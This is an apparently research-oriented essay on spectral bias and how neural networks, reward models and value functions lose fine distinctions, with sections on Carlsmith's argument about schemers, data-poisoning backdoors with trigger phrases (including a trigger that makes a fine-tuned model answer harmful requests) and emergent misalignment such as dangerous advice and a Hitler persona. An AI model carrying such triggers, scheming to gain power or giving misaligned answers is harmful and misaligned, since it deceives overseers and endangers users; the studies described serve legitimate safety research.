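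Many practical rules resemble the all-ones rule. For example, a bank might release a payment only if ten checks all pass. Such a rule is easy to represent, and if a network fails to learn it from random strings, the more likely reason is that 1,023 of the 1,024 possible strings have the same answer, so the exception has little weight in the loss.

Real payments are not random strings, though. If each check passes independently 99 times in 100, all ten pass about 90 per cent of the time, and in those cases changing any one check would change the result. Averaged over all payments, the rule's sensitivity is then about 9.1 instead of 0.02. The rule hasn't changed, and one ReLU unit still computes it. Average sensitivity therefore depends on the inputs as well as the rule, and a high value doesn't always mean that the rule is complicated.

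### Smoothness and the simplicity of a goal

So far "objective" has meant the rule a network is trained to learn. The third view also concerns the goal that a trained system pursues, if it has one. The usual worry is that training favours simple goals over the intended one. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines one form of this argument, that training would tend to produce schemers (systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later) because a schemer's goal can be simpler than the one its designers specified.

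Carlsmith calls discussions of this kind "problematically vague" about what simplicity means and how gradient descent selects for it. He separates several meanings. A goal may be simple because a short computer program could express it, though how short depends partly on the programming language. It may be simple because the network needs few weights to encode it. Some writers call a goal simple because they think it more probable at the outset, which makes the claim that training favours simple goals true by definition.

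Smoothness is different from simplicity. A one-line program can compute parity, even though flipping any one input bit changes the answer. A smooth curve through a hundred arbitrary heights takes about a hundred numbers to write down. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except on Tuesdays. His goal is short to state, but the weight he gives to pain drops abruptly once a week.

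Carlsmith mentions, as possible evidence that gradient descent prefers simple functions, that it would much sooner fit a roughly straight row of dots with a line than with a very complicated curve. This is evidence about smoothness, so using it to predict a system's goals requires the additional claim that those goals are simple in the same sense. Carlsmith also notes a reason for doubt, which is that a preference for simple functions may help because patterns in the world tend to be simple, whereas, unless there are moral facts, there are no true goals for the preference to help find.

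He then estimates how many weights a simpler goal could save, assuming that simplicity means using few weights. Suppose a model with a trillion weights devotes at most 1 per cent of them to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million weights, or a millionth of the model. But a capable model needs the concept of honesty anyway, to understand what people say and what its training rewards. The relevant number is therefore how many extra weights the model needs to pursue a concept it already has.

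A complex goal may need only slightly more of a model's weights than a simple one. Carlsmith imagines a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a thousand trillion, any of which could become its goal. Fifty bits are enough to pick out one of them, so at one weight per bit, a goal of average complexity needs at most about 50 more weights than the simplest, or one part in twenty billion of the model. He compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent things. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but for someone who understands both, pursuing it need not be more complicated.

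On this reasoning, a goal such as "refund everything within thirty days except opened software" takes little more to encode than the version without the exception, provided that the model already distinguishes opened goods from unopened ones. The rule's shape as a function of the input text hardly matters. Carlsmith doubts that one should rely on the picture of a goal as a pointer to a stored concept, and he expects the details of the estimate to be tricky. He still thinks that schemers probably have somewhat simpler goals, though the difference may be very small. Nobody has measured how much it takes to encode such goals in a real model, so the calculation shows only that a fine-grained goal could take little extra to encode.

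### Distinctions that pretraining never needed

But gradient descent also produced the concepts. If training tends to learn coarse patterns first, a model's concepts may be coarse wherever its training data gave little incentive to learn finer distinctions. For example, a GPT-2-XL trained from scratch on sums saw 80 per cent of the possible pairs, yet it learned a method that approximated the answer and often missed by one. Later training can then use a fine distinction only if earlier training happened to produce it.

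In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for waves of period 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of many language models and found them in every model. The waves also appeared in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, with no model involved. They then tested whether a linear classifier could recover a number's remainder from its embedding, scoring it from 0 for chance to 100 for perfect.

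A transformer of about 300 million weights scored 85 on the remainder after division by 10, while an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, scored at chance after training on the same text. Yet the LSTM had the stronger period-10 wave. Its embeddings also varied so much among numbers with the same last digit that the groups overlapped. A fast wave inside a network therefore does not show that the network can use the distinction, and this caution applies to any argument from learned Fourier features.

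Fu and colleagues also altered the training text while keeping the transformer the same. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to how common each was, the waves remained but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. The classifier also did much worse on remainders by 5 and 10 when each training passage contained at most two numbers. The model seems to need text in which numbers appear in meaningful contexts. The optimiser and the network's design also mattered. Adding residual connections to the LSTM let the classifier succeed.

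These results only partly support the reply. They show that a representation can lack a distinction it would have had with a slightly different training set, but they don't show that spectral bias is the reason. When the data, design and optimiser were suitable, the distinction appeared reliably in models from 124 million to 671 billion weights. Ordinary text also gives unusually strong support for remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10, because people write numbers in base 10.

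A pretrained model may have no concept that matches a shop's distinction. Suppose that "opened" in the shop's return policy means that the customer has broken the inner seal, whatever has happened to the outer wrapping. The model probably has concepts for opened boxes and for damaged packaging, and either would give the same answer as the policy on most returns. If it has no concept that matches the inner seal, fine-tuning has to build one from a few examples, and the model will again learn the narrow exceptions slowly.

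Carlsmith's estimate doesn't rule out this problem. If pointing to any existing concept takes at most about 50 weights, pointing to the nearly right concept takes as few weights as pointing to the right one, and the model already has the nearly right one. The system might then pursue a goal that is simple to express in its own concepts but slightly different from what the shop wants. An engineer could check beforehand, as Fu and colleagues did with numbers, by training a linear classifier on the model's internal representations of returns with broken and unbroken seals. If the classifier failed, that would suggest the distinction is missing or hard to reach. If it succeeded, the information would be available to later training, but the trained system might still not act on it.

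## Do language models lose distinctions that rest on a few words?

In a customer's message of several hundred words about software, the single word "opened" or "unopened" can decide whether the shop should pay. If changing one word barely changes a transformer's output, the network will be slow to separate the two messages, as in the calculation where their kernel was 0.9. Proofs and measurements do suggest that transformers respond weakly, on average, to single words. But language models have learned one-word rules from a few hundred examples in experiments with triggers, which are words or phrases that switch a trained model to a different behaviour. All of this evidence concerns training targets and the behaviour they produce, not goals that a system might pursue.

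### Why one word counts for little in a long text

Attention is the central operation of a transformer. For each position in a text, an attention layer scores every position, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. If the weights are equal, changing one word in 1,000 moves the average by a thousandth of the difference between the old word's vector and the new one's.

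The network can give a word more weight by scoring it higher. If its score exceeds all the others by g, its weight among n words is

e^g / (e^g + n − 1).

If a word's attention score is 5 higher than every other word's, it gets 60 per cent of the attention in a text of 100 words, 13 per cent in 1,000 and 1.5 per cent in 10,000. The size of the network's weights limits how large this lead can be, so in any given network the influence of one word eventually falls in inverse proportion to the length of the text.

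*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains why some rules remain easy to learn despite this limit. If a rule depends on one symbol at a known place, that symbol's attention score only has to exceed the others by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the length. A lead of 9.2 gives the symbol half the weight among 10,000. Parity depends on every symbol, and a layer cannot give a large weight to all of them. The network can still compute parity through layer normalisation, which can magnify a difference of one part in a thousand. Earlier researchers built such a transformer by hand, but gradient descent did not find it.

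The difficulty is that the network also magnifies small errors in its own weights. Hahn and Rofin consider a transformer whose output is always 1 or −1, and move its weights a tiny distance in a random direction. They prove that, as inputs grow longer, the average squared change in the output is at least

AS / n,

less a term that shrinks exponentially with the network's width. AS is the average sensitivity of the rule the network computes.

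| Rule | Average sensitivity at 1,000 symbols | Lower bound on the change, for very long inputs | Trained transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the first symbol | 1 | 0 | learn it well |
| Report the more common symbol | about 25 | 0 | learn it, and extend it to longer strings |
| Parity of the whole string | 1,000 | about 1 | learn it with difficulty, and fail on longer strings |

A squared change of 1 is equivalent to the output falling from 1 or −1 to 0, so the slightest disturbance to the settings erases the answer. Gradient descent would have to land almost exactly on a setting that computes parity, and any nearby setting computes something much less sensitive to changes in the input. Fast waves were similarly fragile in the experiment by Rahaman and colleagues. Hahn and Rofin describe the preference for insensitive rules as the counterpart of spectral bias for sequences.

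They tested the prediction by training transformers on strings of 4 to 30 symbols, with ten random initializations for each rule and length. For parity, small random changes to the weights altered the output more as the strings got longer, and this effect grew steadily. For the other rules, the effect was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew with length. When they trained on parity with 25 symbols, the loss dropped suddenly to zero, and at the same moment the network became sensitive to small changes in its weights.

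They also assigned a random yes or no to each of the 1,024 strings of ten symbols, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of them, and had each network label all the strings. The resulting rules were less sensitive than the original ones, and the difference was larger when the network had trained on fewer examples. Because the missing labels were random, the training data could not predict them. The experiment therefore shows which rules the networks tend to learn when the data leave the answer open, and that tendency did no harm in this case.

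The theorem concerns the limit of very long inputs and transformers that read the whole input at once, whereas most language models read from left to right. It also describes the surface that gradient descent moves on, not the path it takes. Predictions based on such a limit can be wrong in practice. The later paper *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights computes a rule that has at least one completely insensitive string, meaning that changing any single symbol in it leaves the answer the same. "Repeat the first symbol" has no such string, because changing the first symbol always changes the answer. By this theory, transformers should be unable to learn it, but they do learn it at practical lengths.

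### Writing down intermediate answers

Parity becomes easy if the network writes down a running answer as it works through the string. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, it writes odd, odd, even, odd. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next symbol, however long the string is. The average sensitivity of each step therefore stays below a fixed number, and the theorem no longer implies any fragility. Hahn and Rofin prove this for every rule that a machine with a fixed number of states can follow by reading one symbol at a time. When they trained a transformer to write out the running parity, it remained robust to disturbances at lengths of around 300.

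This supports the view that designers can remove the difficulty. A shop's assistant could write down what the customer bought, whether it was open and when they bought it before deciding on the refund, so that each step would depend on a few words. But Hahn and Rofin supplied the correct intermediate answers during training, much as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues supplied the slope of each line. Their result doesn't show that a network trained only on final answers would find the steps by itself.

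### How real language models respond to a changed word

Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, measured the preference on ordinary English. They trained a transformer (RoBERTa) and an LSTM with the same number of layers, both from scratch, to judge whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing. They added random noise to the representation of one word piece at a time and counted how often the model's answer changed. The rate was 0.15 for the LSTM and 0.002 for RoBERTa on a collection of paraphrases, and 0.09 and 0.03 on pairs of questions.

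The transformer was 75 times less sensitive on one dataset and three times less sensitive on the other. But the measure averages over all the words in a sentence, most of which don't decide the verdict, and random noise rarely turns "opened" into "unopened". A network could be insensitive to nearly all such noise and still respond correctly to the one word that matters.

A synthetic test by Vasudeva and colleagues addresses decisive words more directly. Every sequence contained two sources of evidence for its label, and either was enough to classify the training examples correctly. One was a special cue that always matched the label, and the other was a group of common symbols, most of which pointed to the correct label. To see which source the network used, the researchers replaced the special cue in the test sequences with the cue for the wrong label.

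In one version, the special cue appeared three times and the vote was 3 to 2. Changing one symbol could overturn the vote but not remove the cue, and the network relied on the cue. In another, the cue appeared once and the vote was 12 to 5. Changing one symbol could remove the cue but not overturn the vote, and the network followed the vote. The network used the cue only when that made its answers less sensitive to changing one symbol.

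The second version resembles the shop's problem. The word "opened" may appear once in a message, among a dozen looser signs of what the customer wants. If those signs predict the right reply on every training example, the network may rely on them and ignore the decisive word, because both rules fit the data, as in the maze with red doors. A few training messages in which the signs point to the wrong reply would distinguish the two rules.

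In *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers*, Bombari and Mondelli (2024) argue that a network needs attention to respond to a single word. They define word sensitivity as the largest relative change in a layer's output from altering one word's representation. In a fully connected layer with random weights, this sensitivity shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of words in the text. Lengthening the text from 100 to 10,000 words therefore reduces that bound to a tenth, and adding layers does not prevent the decline. In an attention layer with random weights, sensitivity stays above a fixed level at any length, as long as each word is represented by somewhat more numbers than the text has words.

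Bombari and Mondelli prove that some change to a given word always makes a constant fraction of the other positions shift nearly all their attention to it. This is compatible with Hahn and Rofin's result because Bombari and Mondelli consider the most disruptive change to one word, while average sensitivity counts all changes equally. They also trained a simple classifier on top of each kind of layer, and proved that the one built on fully connected features cannot learn to separate two sentences that differ in a single word, while the one built on attention features can. Their altered word may not match any real word, but they also give an everyday example in which Llama2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta, reversed its answer about a film review when one word in the request changed from "positive" to "negative".

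### One-word rules that models learn quickly

Research on data poisoning provides the clearest evidence that language models can learn a rule about one word or phrase. In these attacks, someone adds training examples that teach a model to behave normally unless a trigger word or phrase appears.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, trained BERT, an early transformer, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Some training reviews contained a trigger and carried a label the attacker chose. As in the other work on spectral bias, they measured response frequency, treating the text's numerical representation as the input and the classifier's scores as the output. They measured it separately for ordinary reviews and reviews with the trigger.

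On reviews with the trigger, low frequencies made up nearly all of the output throughout training. The high-frequency share was typically about a hundredth of the share on ordinary reviews, where it rose gradually during training. The low-frequency error also fell much faster on reviews with the trigger. The rule is therefore smooth for the network, which learns it early, even though it looks abrupt in the text, where one phrase reverses the label.

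Part of this result follows from how the paper divided the data. Every review with the trigger has the same correct label, so the target over that group is a constant, which has no high frequencies. The paper did not measure the frequency at the boundary between reviews with and without the trigger, where the answer changes. It also used the finding to build a defence, which rescales signals inside the network to help it learn the higher-frequency ordinary task sooner. The defence cut the average success rate of the attacks to below 15 per cent. But it also limits how many weights can change and steers training with a few dozen trustworthy examples, so the drop can't be credited to the rescaling alone.

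Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many examples a model needs to learn such a rule. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more text. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger preceded nonsense. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce nonsense after the trigger and ordinary text otherwise, but with 100, none did.

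For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. According to the argument for underlearning, ignoring such a rare exception should raise the loss too little for training to correct it, but the models learned it anyway. The formula from singular learning theory suggests why the number of documents needed hardly grew with the training set. Ignoring the exception adds a fixed amount of loss for each document that contains it, regardless of how much other text there is, while the penalty for a more complex solution grows only with the logarithm of the total. That logarithm rises by about 17 per cent between the smallest and largest standard training sets, which contain 6 billion and 260 billion word pieces. Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation.

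These models also learned when the rule did not apply. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, using equal numbers of refused requests without the trigger and answered requests with it. Phrases that resembled the trigger rarely made the model answer. Increasing the ordinary training examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of planted examples needed.

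A trigger is an unusually easy exception to learn, though, because it is a distinctive phrase with one consistent effect, and a page of unexpected nonsense produces a large loss on every word. By contrast, a wrong refund produces one small error, and "opened" appears in many messages where it changes nothing. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours would need more data.

### When a learned condition spreads

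A model can learn a behavior in one context and still apply it too widely. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. The rule "misbehave only when coding" would have fitted the training data equally well, but the data contained no ordinary conversations to show where the misbehavior should stop.

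*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time after this training, and 65 per cent when the questions resembled coding tasks. The behaviour was therefore broad but still depended on context. After training on "Evil Numbers", one of Betley and colleagues' original datasets, it appeared only when the prompt resembled the training data.

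Dubiński and colleagues tested what narrows the condition by mixing the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of standard questions. But when a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) asked for answers in a code-like format, the rate was 22 per cent with only 20 per cent insecure code in the mixture. The ordinary conversations had taught the model when to behave well, without removing what it had learned from the code.

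In another dataset, only the fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient, but GPT-4o learned a broader condition that included other topics connected with the sea. After training with 20 per cent fish recipes, it gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave misaligned answers to 8.7 per cent of prompts about boredom on a fishing trip and 4.3 per cent of questions about making quick money in the maritime industry.

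Dubiński and colleagues found a sharper case of this spreading in a dataset from another 2025 paper by Betley's group. Among 3,000 ordinary examples, the dataset had 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, all with the same formatting instruction. After training on it, GPT-4.1 behaved normally without that instruction but identified itself as Hitler 31 per cent of the time with it. Dubiński's group repeated the training with a system prompt that invited unexpected role-play, to make the odd answers look legitimate.

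Most of the new models rarely or never took on the persona when given the formatting instruction without a system prompt. They did so nearly every time with the system prompt from training, and at substantial rates with system prompts that had the opposite meaning or shared only a few words with the original. One new prompt produced the persona in none of one model's answers and 90 per cent of another's, although the two differed only in their random seed for training. When Dubiński and colleagues trained with a different system prompt, only close paraphrases of it brought the persona back.

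Two instructions with opposite meanings can have nearly identical wording, so a preference for smooth rules would produce this kind of error. But the training set did not pair the opposite instruction with normal behaviour, so the error could also be a reasonable guess about a case the data did not settle. The fine-tuning results of Souly and colleagues support the second explanation, since their data included examples without the trigger and the trained behaviour stayed confined to the trigger.

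The source of the training answers also mattered. When GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers that it had generated itself, its wider misbehaviour appeared only under the exact system prompt used in training. When another model had generated the answers, the misbehaviour was about twice as common under that prompt and also appeared under variants of it. Among open models, training on self-generated answers had the same benefit for DeepSeek-V3.1 but not for Qwen3-32B.

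Adding written reasoning to the training examples also lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment rate under the training prompt. The rate was 18.4 per cent in a comparison run without reasoning, and 3.1 per cent when the examples included reasoning that explained why a wrong answer was wanted. When that reasoning was removed from the same examples, the rate was 6.3 per cent. All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on fairly small datasets, and reinforcement learning might give different results.

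### One cue or many

A trigger has the same effect whatever text surrounds it, and transformers learn this kind of rule well. Bhattamishra and colleagues (2023) found in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* that transformers generalise almost perfectly on rules that depend on only a few symbols, even when some training labels are wrong, whereas LSTMs overfit the wrong labels.

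Parity is at the other extreme, and negation in ordinary language behaves like it. "The box was opened" and "it isn't true that the box wasn't opened" mean the same thing, and removing either negation from the second sentence reverses its meaning. But few sentences contain more than two or three negations, so a network rarely needs to track long chains of them.

In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) studied transformers trained on natural language. They made copies of a text dataset that preserved only the interactions among up to a chosen number of words. The models' error on the simpler interactions stopped improving while they were still learning interactions among more words. This order fits the idea that models learn complex interactions later, rather than failing to learn them.

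Errors in the input make rules that depend on several conditions at once even harder to learn. Suppose a shop should refuse a refund only if three conditions all hold, that all eight combinations are equally common, and that its records get each condition right 75 per cent of the time. When the records show all three, the chance that all three really hold is 0.75³, or about 42 per cent. The most accurate prediction is therefore always a refund, even when the records show all three conditions. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) shows that, for randomly chosen rules on a few symbols, the best predictor from noisy inputs tends to be less sensitive than the true rule. Transformers are also biased towards less sensitive rules, so they may learn one even where the true rule could in principle be learned from the noisy data.

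Several factors that mattered in these studies, such as rarity, contrasting examples and the number of interacting words, usually change together. An experiment to separate them could fine-tune one pretrained model on pairs of customer messages that differ in a single word and need opposite replies. The reply would depend on one word in one version, and jointly on two, three or four words in the others, so that changing any of them reversed it. Every version would have the same message length, number of refunds and refusals, and mix of common and rare words. Researchers would record how many examples the model needed before it answered new pairs correctly, with and without written intermediate steps.

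With k yes-or-no words there are 2ᵏ combinations, so the number of examples a model needs would probably grow with k. If the model answered new pairs correctly once it had seen each combination a few times, its earlier mistakes would be due to too few examples of some combinations, and more data would fix them. If it still made mistakes on combinations it had seen hundreds of times, after the training loss had levelled off, that would be strong evidence that transformers lose fine distinctions because they prefer smoother rules.

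## Are learned rewards and value functions too smooth?

Value functions and reward models are networks whose outputs serve as objectives for the rest of a system. If such a network is smoother than the function it should have learned, the objective loses detail. There is good evidence that this can happen to value functions, but the evidence for reward models is much weaker, and some of it suggests the opposite.

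### A simple world with a jagged value function

Most reinforcement learning counts distant rewards for less than near ones. It multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. If s′ is the state that follows s when the agent acts as well as it can, the value of s is

V(s) = R(s) + γ V(s′),

where R(s) is the immediate reward.

Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022), in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, built a simple problem whose optimal value function is very jagged. The state is a number between 0 and 1, and the reward equals the state. The agent has two actions, and for each one a zigzag line with ten turning points at random heights gives the next state as a function of the current one.

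An even simpler zigzag, with only one action, shows why. The action moves the agent from s to 2s if s is below one half and to 2 − 2s otherwise. Plotted against the current state, the next state is a single tooth that rises to 1 and falls back to 0. The state two steps ahead has two teeth, the state three steps ahead has four, and the state ten steps ahead has 512. With γ = 0.9, the reward ten steps ahead has a weight of 0.35, so the value function contains 512 teeth of that height. With γ = 0.5, the weight is 0.001, and those teeth almost vanish.

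Yang and colleagues measured this effect across many random problems of this kind, using a sine wave as the reward. As they lengthened the horizon, more of the value function's power moved to high frequencies. The same happened when they held the horizon at 200 steps and raised γ from 0.1 to 0.99. In these problems, an agent that plans far ahead needs a finer-grained value function than a short-sighted one for the same reward. The effect depends on dynamics that drive neighbouring states apart. If every action moved the agent halfway to the same point, neighbouring states would converge, and distant rewards would add little more than a constant to the value function.

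They then trained a network with four layers of 400 units to learn the values. They first used the usual method, bootstrapping, in which the target for each state is its reward plus γ times the network's own estimate for the next state. After 400 passes through the data, the network underfitted the true function badly. Bootstrapping can preserve errors in the network's estimates, but it was not the only cause, because the same network still underfitted after 400 passes when they gave it the true optimal values as targets. Tripling the depth to twelve layers did not help. With 2,000 passes, however, the original network fitted the function well, so four layers were enough to represent it.

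Fourier features removed the delay. A four-layer network using them fitted the function in 400 passes, even though it learned from its own estimates. Tancik and colleagues found that training the frequencies made little difference in their image experiments, but Yang and colleagues found it important for small networks.

This is a clear case of spectral bias in a learned objective, and it supports the view that the bias is a delay. But a delay can do harm in reinforcement learning. An agent alternates between gathering experience and fitting its value function, and the computing budget limits how many updates it can make before its data and targets change. It may therefore act for a long time on a value function that is too smooth. Yang and colleagues report that Fourier features helped even more on harder control tasks, such as making a simulated four-legged robot run.

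A smooth kernel can also make bootstrapping unstable, because correcting the estimate at one state shifts the estimates at similar states, and some of those are the targets for the next correction. Yang and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees convergence, for small enough steps, if each state's kernel entries with other states are small compared with its entry with itself. When all states are equally common, the other entries may add up to at most (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) of the state's entry with itself, which is about 0.5 per cent for γ = 0.99. In the ReLU kernel of Basri and colleagues, the entry for a single neighbour 10 degrees away is already 94 per cent of the state's entry with itself. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so networks that break it can still converge.

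### What bootstrapping corrects first

Bootstrapping corrects errors that vary quickly from state to state faster than smooth ones, which is the opposite of the order in which a neural network learns. This happens even in a table that stores a separate estimate for every state. If all the estimates are too high by the same amount c, each state's target is too high by γc, so its apparent error is only (1 − γ)c, or 0.01c for γ = 0.99. If the estimates instead alternate between too high by c and too low by c at successive steps along the agent's path, the apparent error is (1 + γ)c, or 1.99c. Training therefore removes the alternating error 199 times faster than the constant one.

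Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, derived the general rule that each pattern of error in a value table shrinks at a rate of 1 − γλ, where λ is the pattern's eigenvalue in the matrix of probabilities for moving from one state to another. λ is 1 for a constant pattern and −1 for a fully alternating one. If the value table learned from the rewards that actually followed each state, instead of from its own estimates, every pattern would shrink at the same rate.

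In this result, "smooth" describes a function that changes little from one state to the state that follows, rather than between states that look alike. A value function can be smooth in this sense and still differ sharply between similar states. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, values can reach 100, but the formula for V implies that the value changes by at most 1 in a single step. In the toy problem, the same function is jagged when plotted against the state.

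The kernel of a network trained by bootstrapping therefore favours similar values for similar inputs, while the targets lead the network to fit differences between successive states before the overall level. Lyle and colleagues measured how much an update on one state changed the values of others in agents that learned Atari games. In games with frequent rewards, the trained networks came to resemble lookup tables, in which an update affects little besides its own state. They generalised less between states than networks with random weights did. Agents trained without any reward did not change in this way.

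This weakened generalisation. Lyle and colleagues trained agents on ten levels of each game in ProcGen, a suite of 16 games that generates new levels automatically. They then trained a fresh network to copy each trained agent. On new levels the copy generally did as well as the original or better, with clear gains in five games. They attribute the improvement to the copy never having to fit the rough early targets. By this account, these agents were not smooth enough, at least early in training.

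Yang and colleagues saw a related error in their toy problem. Many algorithms keep training stable by computing targets from a delayed copy of the network. With such a copy, the learned values differed from the true ones by a large constant, even with Fourier features. The offset disappeared when they removed the copy. A constant offset is perfectly smooth, so a value function can capture fine detail and still have the wrong overall level.

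### Scattered rewards and noisy targets

The placement of rewards also affects how fast a network learns their value. In *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, Bordelon, Masset and colleagues (2023) analysed an agent wandering over a square. Its value estimate was a weighted sum of fixed features, each a bump centred on one location. They split the value function into components that bootstrapping learns at different speeds, and calculated that the fast components made up a larger share of it for a dense reward, spread over much of the square, than for a sparse one. In simulations, the error also fell faster for the dense reward.

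Accurate values take longer to learn when a goal gives reward in only a few places, even if the rule for the reward is short. Designers often address this with reward shaping, which adds rewards calculated from a chosen function of the state, φ. These extra rewards cancel along the agent's path, so the network only has to learn the value function V minus φ. Bordelon and colleagues showed that a well-chosen φ shifts this difference into components that are learned quickly. A designer who knows where the fine detail lies can therefore build it into φ by hand.

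They also found a source of error unrelated to smoothness. Each update relies on a few sampled paths and on the current estimates, so the targets keep fluctuating. With a fixed learning rate η, discount factor γ and B paths per update, the error stops falling at a level proportional to ηγ²/B, so doubling the number of paths halves the remaining error. This error vanishes when γ = 0, which is ordinary supervised learning. It appeared even when they used Fourier features to learn values in MountainCar, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A value function can therefore be inaccurate without being too smooth, and adding frequencies will not remove error caused by noise. The theory assumes fixed features and an agent whose behaviour does not change, so it leaves out much of what happens in a deep network.

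### Too much capacity for detail

The toy value function was jagged, so adding high frequencies helped. In *Beyond ReLU*, Yazdannik, Tayefi and Sanisales (2025) used three standard control tasks to test what happens as a network's capacity to represent high frequencies grows. They fed the network Chebyshev polynomials of each input. These curves swing between −1 and 1, and the curve of degree n crosses zero n times, so a higher degree allows finer variation.

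On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, an ordinary network scored 250.5. Polynomials up to degree 4 raised the score to 347.9, but polynomials up to degree 8 lowered it to 144.0. On MountainCar, every degree tested beat the ordinary network, scoring about −112 compared with −132.3. On Acrobot, a harder task with a two-part pendulum, degree 8 did about as well as the ordinary network and the lower degrees did worse.

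Yazdannik and colleagues interpret the CartPole result as something like overfitting of a simple value function. This is plausible and matches the bandwidth trade-off that Tancik and colleagues found. But each score averages only three runs, and the experiment did not measure the frequencies of the learned functions.

Fourier features can also make a network less sensitive to low-frequency changes in its input while making it more sensitive to high-frequency ones. *Fourier Features Let Agents Learn High Precision Policies with Imitation Learning* (2026) reports this for networks that copy demonstrated actions. These networks choose actions and do not estimate values, so the result is only suggestive here.

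### One wrong word in a fluent answer

A reward model for a language model usually learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one a person preferred. If the two answers score r₁ and r₂, the model's predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

Training raises this probability for the answers people chose. Nothing in the procedure states what made one answer better.

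Older tests of reward models often paired a good answer from a strong language model with a bad answer from a weak one, so a reward model could score well by recognising which answer came from the stronger model. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) removed that clue in *RM-Bench* by using the same strong model for nearly all the answers. For chat questions, they had the model insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled many answers and picked a correct and an incorrect one. A safety set pairs suitable replies with needless refusals or harmful answers.

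In one of their examples, a reward model with 8 billion weights gave a score of 4.48 to a correct answer, which said that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding seven words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the end of the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, a change about 19 times as large as the one caused by the error.

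RM-Bench measures the influence of content and style separately. For each prompt, it has a correct and a wrong answer, each written in a concise version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons. In three, both answers have the same style, so only the content differs. In another three the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in the last three the wrong answer does. A reward model that always preferred the more elaborate style would get the last three wrong. Skywork-Reward, a leading reward model in 2024, was right in 70.1 per cent of all comparisons but in only 46.6 per cent of those where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style.

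Scores have since risen, but the test remains unsolved. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that writes out its reasoning. It lists the differences between two answers, marks each as material or immaterial, and turns the material ones into criteria before giving a verdict. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on RM-Bench, where guessing would give 50%.

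| Judge | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RightDiff, 8 billion weights | 73.1 | 75.9 | 63.2 | 92.4 | 76.1 |
| JudgeLRM, 8 billion weights | 54.2 | 86.4 | 65.5 | 91.3 | 74.4 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 67.2 | 67.5 | 63.6 | 91.7 | 72.5 |
| ArmoRM, which gives a score without reasoning | 67.8 | 57.5 | 53.1 | 92.4 | 67.7 |

Chen and colleagues describe their overall result as state of the art, but the proprietary judges in their comparison date from 2024, so the table does not show how well the strongest current language models would do. Even a judge that explicitly searches for material differences chose the wrong answer in about a quarter of the chat comparisons.

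### Different scores for equally good answers

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, found that popular reward models give different scores to equally good answers, a problem they call oversensitivity. If learned rewards were simply too smooth, we would instead expect them to give nearly equal scores too often.

They define two measures. Let u be the true quality of an answer, r its score, and ε a tolerance below which a difference in scores counts as a tie. For two answers a and b to the same prompt:

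- discriminative ability is the probability that r(a) exceeds r(b) by more than ε, given that u(a) is greater than u(b);
- specificity is the probability that r(a) and r(b) differ by no more than ε, given that u(a) equals u(b).

Ordinary accuracy tests measure only discriminative ability, because they contain no ties. Their example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has many correct answers. ArmoRM scored eight names:

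| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | yes | 0.084 |
| Simona Halep | yes | 0.074 |
| Barbora Strýcová | yes | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | yes | 0.042 |
| Jack Sock | no | 0.035 |
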